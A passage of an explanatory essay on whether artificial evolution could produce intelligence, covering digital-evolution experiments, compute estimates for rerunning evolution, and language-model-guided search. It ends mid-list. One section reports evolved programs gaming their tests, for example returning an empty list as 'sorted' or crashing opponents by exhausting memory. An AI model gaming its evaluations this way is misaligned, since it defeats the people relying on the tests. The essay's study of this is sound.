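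In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish tested whether Tierra's programs had become more complex. He estimated how many of a program's instructions mattered by finding how much of the program could change without affecting its interactions with other programs. He also gave longer programs more processor time so that short programs had no advantage.

The longest programs grew from 80 instructions to 526, but their complexity did not increase. Ray's original program had a complexity of about 70 instructions. In Standish's sample, the nine types that first appeared after 2 billion executed instructions had complexities between 26 and 44, and one of those was 397 instructions long. Most of the extra code was padding, much as in Langdon's trees. Standish warned that the run was fairly short and that a different definition of behaviour would give different figures. Tierra had started with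 a human-designed program, and evolution seems mainly to have produced simpler programs that exploited it.

### Avida: a complex ability with and without stepping stones

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, rewards programs for doing something besides copying themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) is the most direct test of partial credit for programs. It used Avida to examine whether a complex ability could evolve by random mutation, and whether this depended on rewards for simpler abilities.

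The ability was a logic function called EQU, short for "equals". A program reads two strings of 32 bits and must output a third string with a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ. It earns no reward if any bit is wrong. Only one of the 26 instructions in Avida's language performs logic. It outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. A program must use this operation at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

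Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic operations. The program had 50 instructions, 35 of which did nothing. Copying errors produced roughly one mutation for every four or five offspring, and each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

The researchers rewarded nine logic functions by giving programs that performed them more processor time. The two easiest doubled a program's share, and EQU multiplied it by 32. These factors multiply together, so a program that performed all nine would get about 33 million times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none. The researchers then removed some of the rewards:

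| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs on average, about 21 million against 12 million. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection had no intermediate steps to favor on the way to EQU. No successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a success rate of a few percent, but not with anything near 46 percent.

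EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 ways of leaving out one or two simpler functions, so no particular one was essential. The populations also took very different routes to EQU, with lines of descent that took between 51 and 721 steps, although 16 mutations could in principle have turned the ancestor into a program that performed it.

Lenski and colleagues traced one of these lines in full. EQU appeared at step 111, and of those 111 steps, 45 were helpful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. Step 110 destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers undid that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected step 110, but in Avida a program with a harmful mutation can still reproduce, and this one did.

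The researchers anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing an ability that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a good answer for biology, where nobody claims that complex organs arise without useful intermediate stages. It is less helpful to anyone who wants to evolve intelligence, because the result depended on people who could list simpler abilities that shared parts with the one they wanted. In the program the researchers traced, 22 of the 35 instructions that EQU needed were also used for simpler functions.

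Avida also ran out of new functions to reward, because the traced population could perform all nine by step 306 of 344.

### Why a fixed test runs out

Evolution under a fixed fitness function can stop producing new abilities because candidates reach the top score, as in Avida, or because they find a way to score well without the ability the designer wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) collects cases of the second kind. A system for repairing a faulty sorting program produced a version that returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because nothing in it was out of order. Simulated creatures meant to evolve fast movement grew tall and scored well by falling over. A program that played a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board chose squares so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed.

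These solutions are somewhat ingenious, and each does exactly what the test rewarded. They also show why longer runs can be wasteful, since selection keeps improving a trick once it scores well.

Evolution can also stall when selection depends on survival instead of a score. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) evolved small neural networks that could reproduce for as long as they stayed alive in a game. In Pong, where missing the ball meant death, the networks found a spot where the paddle could stay still while the opponent returned the ball to it forever. In Space Invaders, winning ended the game, so they shot every alien but one and then dodged its fire. In the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, a network that never dropped the pole appeared after about 300 organisms. Its copies soon filled the population,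 and selection stopped because none of them died.

### Rewarding novelty, rivals and new problems

In 2011 Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published the best-known test of novelty search, which rewards new behaviour instead of a high score. Simulated robots had to reach a point in a maze full of dead ends, some of which led close to the target. Only 3 of 40 runs succeeded when selection favoured robots that finished near the target, compared with 39 of 40 when it favoured robots that finished somewhere new.

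The result shows how badly an obvious fitness function can mislead, but novelty search succeeded partly because the maze's walls limited the number of new places a robot could go. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search rarely reached the target. Someone also has to decide which differences count as new. The robot's final position is a sensible choice for a maze, but programs in general can differ in endless ways that aren't useful.

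In coevolution, the tests evolve along with the solutions, so they keep changing. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put 16 numbers in order. His best network needed 65 comparisons at first. He then let the test lists evolve too, rewarding lists that exposed mistakes, and the best network needed 61, one more than the best known human design. The changing tests kept the networks from getting stuck on designs that worked well only on easy lists.

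But an arms race doesn't always lead to improvement. Rivals can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new winner losing to some forgotten strategy. Pairing problems with solvers can also put too little pressure on either to improve. Gregor and Besse describe a system in which a maze survives if some robot can solve it, and a robot survives if it can solve some maze. The system maintained many kinds of solution, but in their view it behaved somewhat like a random walk through solvable mazes.

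POET, which Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, adds more pressure. It evolves obstacle courses together with two-legged simulated walkers:

1. Start with flat ground and one walker.
2. Make altered copies of the existing courses, for example with wider gaps or higher stumps.
3. Keep the new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the present walkers, favouring those least like earlier courses.
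4. Improve each walker on its own course by trying small random changes to its neural network.
5. From time to time, try walkers on each other's courses, and let one take over a course if it does better there.

POET's walkers completed the hardest courses. Walkers trained on those courses from the start failed, and so did walkers trained on steadily harder courses leading up to them. The transfers in step 5 seem to have been important. In one case, a walker that shuffled along flat ground on one knee moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. Its descendant then returned to the flat ground and replaced the shuffler.

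The first version of POET still ran short of new problems because it described every course with only a few numbers. A 2020 version could generate much more varied terrain. The number of courses that were both new and eventually solved levelled off in the original system but was still rising in the newer one when the run ended. This is among the best evidence that evolving the problems delays a stall. However, every problem was a stretch of ground to walk across, so the system could run forever without producing any ability other than walking.

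### Programs that begin to copy themselves

All the digital worlds described so far began with a method of reproduction that a person had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead started with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each and no fitness function. The computer read the strings as code in a tiny programming language that can copy bytes from one place to another. In each round, it joined random pairs of strings end to end, ran each pair as a single program, and then separated the halves. A program could therefore overwrite itself or its partner.

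In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, a program that copied itself over its partners spread through the whole "soup" within 16,000 rounds. These takeovers rarely happened because a self-copying program was present at the start. In runs of only 128 rounds, self-copying programs took over in just 3 of 1,000 runs, compared with 22 percent of runs in which the researchers planted one by hand. Takeovers happened about as often without random mutations, and the researchers concluded that the main cause was programs rewriting themselves and one another.

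Two of them, working with three other people, have since weakened that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copying program as soon as it appears, instead of waiting for it to take over. They could then compare the soup with random search:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in the soup | 5 million |
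| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one extra helpful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

The soup did six times better than plain random typing, but worse than random typing on a better keyboard. The better keyboard required a little knowledge of the language, so that search was not entirely uninformed. One in 29 million is about the chance of typing a particular 25-bit string, so self-copying programs in this language are easy enough to find by random typing. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search.

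Self-copying programs are much harder to produce in other languages. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they could write by hand was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a modified version of the language. If that exact 25-byte program were the only one that could copy itself, random bytes would produce it about once in 10^60 attempts.

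Random typing cannot spread a program once it has appeared, and selection can begin only when programs spread. In soups that used the instruction set of the Z80, a 1970s microprocessor, new kinds of self-copier often replaced older ones several times. Early kinds copied themselves two bytes at a time, and later ones used a single instruction that copies a whole block. The programs improved without a fitness function, but only at copying themselves, which was all that the soup favoured.

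In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes into 32 groups and assigned each group a formula to calculate. In each round, a program that got the right answers had at least a 70 percent chance of interacting with another program, and a higher chance if it needed few steps. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance. Programs still had to copy themselves, so the code for copying and the code for calculating had to fit in the same 32 bytes.

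At first, self-copying conflicted with solving tasks. The early self-copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later ones needed only a few bytes, and the number recovered and rose. Contact between groups made the biggest difference to the harder formulas. Completely separate groups solved nothing beyond straight-line formulas. When 5 percent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, groups also solved formulas with squares and cubes, using material from groups with easier tasks.

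The researchers also tried giving each task its own population, 32 times as large, with a graded reward for numerically close answers. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, and the graded reward made no significant difference. A program whose answer is off by one may be very different from a correct one, much as a useless constant scored well on Koza's exercise. In Avida and the linked groups, the partial credit that helped was for solving a different, simpler problem.

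Those simpler problems were hard to choose in advance. A single population that worked through the tasks from easy to hard did markedly worse on squares and cubes than one that followed a route the linked groups had taken. This supports the case for letting a population find its own stepping stones, although people had still picked all 32 formulas. Populations also solved more of the harder tasks when copying was built in rather than left to evolve. Requiring programs to evolve self-copying from scratch therefore looks like a handicap for anyone who mainly wants capable programs, though it is interesting for the study of life's origin. Cicala and colleagues acknowledge a ceiling on what could evolve, partly because of the 32-byte limit.

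### Which ingredients are missing?

Taylor argues that open-ended evolution has five requirements. His paper and the experiments above suggest how far digital worlds meet them:

| Requirement | Position in digital worlds |
|---|---|
| Individuals that survive long enough to reproduce | Tierra and Avida meet it by preventing programs from overwriting one another, which also limits how they can interact |
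| A medium that allows a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions | Largely unmet: programs can evolve new calculations, but seldom new senses or new ways of acting on the world |
| Parents that can have more complex offspring | Tierra meets it in principle, though the machinery that reads the code cannot evolve |
| Mutations that often lead to other workable organisms | Met in places, such as Avida with all nine rewards, but nobody knows how to guarantee it |
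| A continuing drive to change | Mostly unmet: once programs have adapted to a simple, fixed world, little pushes them further |

Taylor claims that the five requirements are both necessary and sufficient. Nobody can test whether they are sufficient yet, because no artificial system clearly meets them all. The second requirement also comes close to assuming the result, since the best evidence that a medium allows unlimited variety would be that variety keeps appearing. The list is more useful for explaining why systems stall. Tierra's programs competed with each other, but in a very simple environment, and Avida's programs ran out of rewards. POET kept generating problems, but its walkers had fixed bodies and their only task was walking. *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) repeats the finding that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau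 in complexity.

### Bacteria that keep getting fitter

Lenski, who led the Avida study, also set up the best-known comparison with living things. In 1988 he started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks of sugar solution. Every day, researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask, where it grows for six to seven generations. They freeze samples at intervals so that they can later make evolved bacteria compete with their ancestors. Fitness is how fast the evolved bacteria grow relative to the ancestor in the same flask.

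In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for the first 50,000 generations. One of them approaches a maximum and the other, a power law, does not:

fitness after t generations = (1 + bt)^a

The power law fitted the data better. When the researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted the remaining 30,000 more accurately. By the end, the bacteria were growing about 70 percent faster than their ancestor.

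The exponent a is only about 0.1, so the gains shrink quickly. Once t is large, doubling the number of generations multiplies fitness by only 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and doubling fitness takes about 1,000 times as many generations (2^10 = 1,024). Although the curve rises without limit, bacterial fitness presumably cannot, since no cell can divide infinitely fast. But the data show that fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, even in a constant, very simple environment.

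Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants in the present environment, and that is often something simpler, so fitness can rise without complexity rising. All 12 populations lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar that was not in the flasks, and the loss made them slightly fitter. Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* reports that the bacteria altered some genes substantially and discarded others. Tierra's parasites also prospered by losing their copying code.

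New abilities appeared, but rarely. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the 12 populations began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start and that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) explains that this change depended on earlier mutations in that population, rather than on all the necessary mutations arriving at once. The earlier mutations had probably made no difference to fitness when they occurred. On the experiment's website, The LTEE, Lenski writes that he had made the environment as simple as possible, which limited the opportunities for new functions, and that the bacteria proved him wrong.

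The citrate eaters are better evidence of open-endedness than the fitness curve is, because they gained a new ability rather than just growing faster. But they are weak evidence about intelligence, because nothing in the flask selects for learning or planning. The bacteria's fitness could follow the power law for millions of generations without any progress toward either.

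## How much computation would repeating evolution take?

The bacteria in Lenski's flasks have been evolving for a few decades, while our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends on a computer being able to do comparable work within a human lifetime. Several people have tried to estimate how much computation that would take. They count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. FLOPS measures speed, in operations per second.

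### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start from the first nervous systems and ignore everything earlier. Computers run on electricity, so nobody who wants to evolve intelligent software has to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. This leaves out most of the organisms that have ever lived, since the world holds about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells but only about 10^19 insects. They count neurons rather than animals because testing the candidates is usually the most expensive part of artificial evolution, and testing a brain means running it. Their estimate goes as follows:

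1. Give each of the 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5. This makes 10^24 neurons alive at any one time, which is deliberately generous, since many smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which makes 10^25. (The people alive before farming add fewer than 10^18.)
3. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and a realistic model of a neuron's electrical activity takes 1.2 million. More detail could raise this to about 10^10, while models that treat neurons in groups could lower it to about 1.
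4. Multiply by 10^9, so that a billion years pass in one year.

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. Their inputs do give that high end, but they give a low end of 10^34. A low end of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation every 17 minutes, which is far less than any model they list uses.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest computer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. A century of growth at that rate would give about 10^31 FLOPS, which is just enough for the printed low end but 1,000 times too little for the corrected one.

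A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the full computation takes between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. A slower computer could do the same computation over a longer time.

Cotra (2020) made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, but her aim was to predict when people could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her six yardsticks, the "evolution anchor", assumes our methods are about as efficient as natural selection.

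Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOPS, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared, their computation adds up to 10^41 FLOP. Large brains add little to this total because, although today's seven billion people do nearly as much computing as all those worms, there were no people for most of that time.

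The two estimates agree at the low end, partly by coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure works out to about 33 operations a second per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would need about 10^43 FLOP. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast. Her main anchors, based on the size of neural networks, ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

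### The cost of a world to live in

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a rerun of evolution must simulate the surroundings too. For example, training a program to play Go requires simulating the board as well as running the player.

Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected attempts to put a price on this. Some of them cover a whole rerun and others only the surroundings:

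| What the computer simulates for about a billion years | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One copy of the video game Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 |
| The atmosphere, in as much detail as current models | 4 × 10^29 |
| Brains only (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Everything that the Earth's energy supply could have computed | 10^45 |
| Atoms: those in 10 billion people, times a million for the rest of nature | 10^60 |

The Minecraft figure is misleadingly low because it covers only the hardware that serves one player, and Cotra's world has 10^21 worms. Running a separate copy for each worm would take 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the 10^41 for the brains. The figure for the atmosphere is negligible by comparison. The figure of 10^60 assumes only one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is much too low, but there is little reason to think that evolving intelligence requires simulating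 every atom.

Ege Erdil derived his figure of 10^45 from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. He divided the energy that the Earth receives from the sun each year by this limit, then reduced the result by a factor of about 10^11 because real systems fall far short of the limit and most sunlight drives nothing that computes. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of a human brain and of a human body, and got 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 respectively. They propose the lower figure as an upper bound, but point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Their figure therefore doesn't limit how much computation a rerun would take.

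They originally hoped to find the crudest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up after about 15 hours because any answer would have rested on a guess about what evolution could have done, rather than on what it did.

Shulman and Bostrom are more hopeful because they think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning could work better than a copy of nature and need far less computation. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how to build one. POET's obstacle courses needed little computation because they tested only walking, and only walking evolved. Robots in the real world wouldn't need a simulated environment, but they would have to operate in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating important parts of evolution this way might take millions of years.

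### How far away are today's computers?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may have used more, but companies seldom publish the figure. Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is 2 × 10^14 times as large. This compares only the amount of arithmetic, because training of this kind uses calculus to work out which way to adjust a network's numbers, which evolution does not do.

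Exponential growth could close even this gap fairly soon. The largest training runs have recently grown by something like five times a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, gives a lower figure of 3.6, which comes from Epoch's data. These are the waits, counted from Grok 4:

| Computation needed | Growing 5 times a year | Growing 3.6 times a year | Growing 10 times every 6.7 years |
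|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP (Cotra) | 20 years | 26 years | 96 years |
| 5 × 10^48 FLOP (a copy of Minecraft for each worm) | 31 years | 40 years | 147 years |
| 3 × 10^51 FLOP (Shulman and Bostrom's high end) | 35 years | 45 years | 166 years |

The last column assumes that only the hardware improves, at the pace Shulman and Bostrom reported. Recent growth was faster because companies also spent more and ran their computers for longer. Neither spending nor running time can keep growing like that for 20 years. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, spending and running time together must grow by a factor of 3.5 a year to maintain the fivefold pace. At that rate, a run that now costs $100 million would cost about $10^19 after 20 years, roughly 100,000 times the world's annual economic output.

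Suppose instead that spending on a single run rose from $100 million to $1 trillion and stopped there. Better hardware would still have to provide the remaining factor of 2 × 10^10, which would take 69 years at the old pace. The hardware would also have to become far more energy-efficient. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would use about as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in 25,000 years.

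Better methods can reduce the computation needed. Astral Codex Ten reports that algorithms for training leading models have become about three times as efficient each year. Cotra had expected much slower progress, which is the main reason her central forecast of the 2050s now looks too late. But people designed those algorithms to train neural networks, and the gains would not automatically reduce the computation that blind evolution needs. If AI arrives sooner than Cotra expected, that would not by itself support the idea of rerunning evolution.

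### Why our own existence proves little

A rerun of evolution might fail even with enough computation to carry it out. If evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one planet in 10^20, everyone who looked back on their own planet's history would still see a success. Because of this observer selection effect, evolution's success on Earth does not show that a second run of the same size would work.

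How much we can learn from our existence depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

One answer, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as though you were picked at random from the people who exist. After heads you were certain to get a low room number, and after tails you had a 1 percent chance, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that you should expect to be in a world with many people, because you are more likely to exist there. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing a low number cancels that advantage,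 so the probability of heads is one half.

Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, since every evolved civilisation finds that it evolved. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because more observers would then exist. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000. The self-indication assumption boosts the easy case over this one by a factor of about 10^1000, enough to overwhelm practically any other evidence.

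That would rescue the argument's premise that intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve. But the same reasoning also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many people like us, as long as we give that idea any chance to begin with. There is some reason to doubt a principle that settles a biological question without biological evidence, so the evidence from other species and from the dates of evolutionary events still matters.

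### What octopuses and dates can rule out

The observer selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own line of descent, but not in any other. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us, and a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Once a nervous system like that worm's existed, therefore, evolving abilities like these cannot have required extraordinary luck.

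In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman lists three explanations that remain possible:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from that starting point.
- The step from a crow, an octopus or a chimpanzee to a human is very hard.
- The worm happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

The last possibility is less odd than it sounds. Eyes evolved many times, but they all use a family of light-sensitive proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. The brains of octopuses and crows might also work in ways that cannot scale up to human intelligence, just as a chess program cannot easily learn other skills. The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, since the first species to develop technology may prevent others from evolving it.

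The timing of our evolution is another kind of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for roughly another billion, so we appeared about four-fifths of the way through. The physicist Brandon Carter drew the pessimistic conclusion that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so most planets become uninhabitable first. He argued that nothing connects the two times, so they are unlikely to be similar, and that if intelligence typically needed much less time, we should have appeared much earlier.

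The economist Robin Hanson showed that the same dates limit how many lucky breaks evolution can have needed. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable life. If a planet completes n hard steps in time, the chance that it does so in the first four-fifths of its habitable life is 0.8^n. For seven steps this is 21 percent, so our timing would be slightly unusual. For 100 steps it is about 2 in 10 billion. A planet that completed hundreds of hard steps would almost always finish them near the end of its habitable life.

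The dates of evolutionary steps cannot show how hard each step was. Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. Even if one lock would normally take a million years, those people will have spent only about 12 to 18 minutes on it on average. Similarly, a few steps on the way to human intelligence could have been almost impossibly unlikely without the dates showing it. However, the model suggests that more than one hard step is unlikely to have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago.

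If intelligence evolved on Earth by luck, a rerun would need more computation, though perhaps not in proportion to the odds against it. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the chance of completing n hard steps grows in proportion to t^n, where t is the time available. With six steps and odds of one planet in 10^20, a single run about 2,000 times as long would probably succeed (2,000 is roughly the sixth root of 10^20). With three steps, it would have to be about 5 million times as long. Erdil similarly puts the correction for luck at no more than a factor of about a million. With only one hard step, however, the run would have to be 10^20 times as long.

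### How much waste could an engineer avoid?

An engineer could avoid much of the waste in natural evolution, which was not aimed at producing intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that large brains use energy and take a long time to mature, so natural selection often works against them. In a very dangerous environment, few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. A great deal of selection also goes into contests between parasites and immune systems, and the same fatal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could select directly for intelligence, make the tests gradually harder, and notice when a population was stuck. Populations could also be smaller, because their sizes in nature were not chosen to save computation.

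Shulman and Bostrom say the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, which means nobody knows how large they would be. If we start from Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP, saving 5 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36, which is still far out of reach. Saving 10 leaves 10^31, which training runs would reach in about six years if they keep growing fivefold a year. Saving 25 leaves 10^16, which a laptop could do in a few hours. Artificial evolution has already used far more computation than that without producing general intelligence, so savings on that scale would have to come from methods nobody has found yet.

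Several considerations could offset these reductions in computation. Simulating the environment would itself take computation, and we may have been lucky that evolution produced intelligence. Jennifer Lin raised another problem in a review of Cotra's report. Evolution chose among possible brains, and a computer would need a way to describe a comparable range of designs. Lin thinks this range is much larger than the range of neural networks researchers were using in 2020, and that nobody knows how to specify it. The experiments with evolving programs support her concern, because the same task could be easy in one representation and nearly impossible in another.

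### How much information can selection gather?

Another approach is to ask how fast selection can build a design. The neuroscientist Robert Worden derived a limit in 1995 and defended it in a later paper. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) measures information by how much selection narrows the range of traits in a species. If half a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection leaves only blue, the species has gained one bit.

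On this measure, a species whose pairs have N offspring on average can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. This is because in a stable population two of the N offspring survive to replace their parents, and selecting one in N/2 provides log₂(N/2) bits of information. The limit is one bit for four offspring and three bits for 16, and it applies to all of an animal's traits combined.

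Worden applies the limit to brains. Animals with brains have gone through about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went towards the brain, its design contains at most about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Kurzweil's estimate for the whole human genome was 18 times as large. The rapid growth of the human brain began about 2 million years ago, or perhaps 80,000 generations ago. Even at a full bit per generation, this period would add less than 1 percent to the total, so Worden concludes that human brains are mostly a larger version of an old design.

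David MacKay, a physicist, reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, an organism's genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and its fitness is the number of good bits, as in OneMax. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. With mutation alone, the population gains about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes (recombination), it gains on the order of √G bits. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same two rates.

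The square root comes from the spread of fitness in the population. If the bits are random, the number of good ones varies from one organism to another by roughly √G, and removing the lower half of the population raises the average by a sizable fraction of that spread. Without recombination, the spread then shrinks because offspring resemble the surviving parents. Recombination keeps producing new mixtures, some better than either parent. If half of 100 million bits are good at the start, selection needs about 50 million generations to correct the rest at one bit per generation, but only tens of thousands with recombination.

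Worden rejects MacKay's model because real fitness doesn't add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme fails, and the parts of an eye or a brain are useful only together. His example is a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. The chance of getting all 40 bits at once is about one in a trillion, so he supposes the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits each. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population, which gives a rate of only 0.03 bits per generation.

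Worden is right that MacKay's assumption is generous, but he goes too far in dismissing it. He says fitness is more like a product than a sum. This makes no difference in MacKay's model unless a factor can be zero, because selection there depends only on how organisms rank, and multiplying positive factors ranks them the same way as adding the factors' logarithms. Worden also sees no way for recombination to make an improvement spread faster, but recombination can speed up evolution by letting independent improvements spread at the same time instead of one after another. His ten stages must happen in order, so they cannot benefit from this. He and MacKay disagree mainly about how many improvements are useful on their own.

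The same kind of reasoning gives a rough minimum for software. A test that only decides whether to keep or discard a candidate supplies at most one bit of information, so a design of 10 million bits needs at least 10 million such tests. If each test runs a human-sized brain for 20 years, at Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOPS for a human brain, the total is about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, or 10 billion times less than her evolution anchor. No known search comes close to gaining a full bit from every test, and Worden's figure of 10 million bits may be wrong. Still, the obstacle to evolving intelligence seems to be finding a fitness function and a representation that make most tests informative, rather than the limit on information per test.

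### What would faster computers buy?

Imagine that someone did obtain 2 × 10^14 times as much computing power, enough to get from Grok 4 to Cotra's 10^41. The benefit would depend almost entirely on the fitness landscape:

| How progress works | What the extra power buys, if each trial costs the same |
|---|---|
| Every small step earns credit (OneMax) | A problem of 2.6 × 10^15 bits instead of 100 |
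| Gains shrink as they did for Lenski's bacteria | About 27 times the fitness |
| Several bits out of 100 must change at once | About seven more simultaneous changes |
| Only the complete answer earns credit (Needle) | About 47 more bits |

The figure for bacteria extends a curve that researchers fitted to 50,000 generations, so it shows only how slowly such a curve rises. Speed helps a great deal when a search can take many small steps that each improve the score. But when the difficulty grows exponentially, even the computation Cotra estimates for all of evolutionary history would let a search guess fewer than six more bytes by chance.

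## What changes when a trained model proposes the variations?

More computing power lets a blind search make more guesses, but language models trained on large amounts of human code made it practical to make better ones. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced random mutation with such a model and measured the difference.

One experiment started with a correct program that adds up four bits and returns 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, then planted up to five bugs in it. The first four bugs each misnamed a variable, and the fifth made the program use the remainder after dividing by 3 instead of 2. Random mutation and a small language model each had to repair every bug in a single change. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs rose, and none of 100,000 attempts repaired all five. The language model, trained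 on programmers' edits from the code-sharing site GitHub, could repair all five.

The typing monkey faces the same exponential fall. If a random change repairs a particular bug one time in 20, it will repair five independent bugs about one time in 3.2 million. But the four wrong names aren't independent, because a programmer who corrects one will normally correct the others too. The model's success rate held up through the first four bugs and dropped only with the fifth, which was a different kind of bug.

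The experiment put random mutation at a disadvantage by allowing only one step. With more steps, an evolving population could repair the bugs one at a time, but only if each repair raised its score. Partial repairs to this program would not, because parity gives no partial credit, as with the lamp and its switches. The experiment also favored the model, since parity is a common exercise and the training data probably included correct versions of it.

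A second experiment moved further from the model's training data, using programs that described two-dimensional walking robots for Sodarace, a simulator that data did not include. The researchers started from one mediocre design they had written by hand. They repeatedly asked the model for a change, using instructions such as "Small change to make_walker function", and kept the best robot of each type instead of only the best overall. The search produced hundreds of thousands of programs for working robots. The model used its general knowledge of how people change Python programs, and the search got its information about walking from the simulator.

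### The loop with a model inside it

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a procedure that comes to this:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores any version of it.
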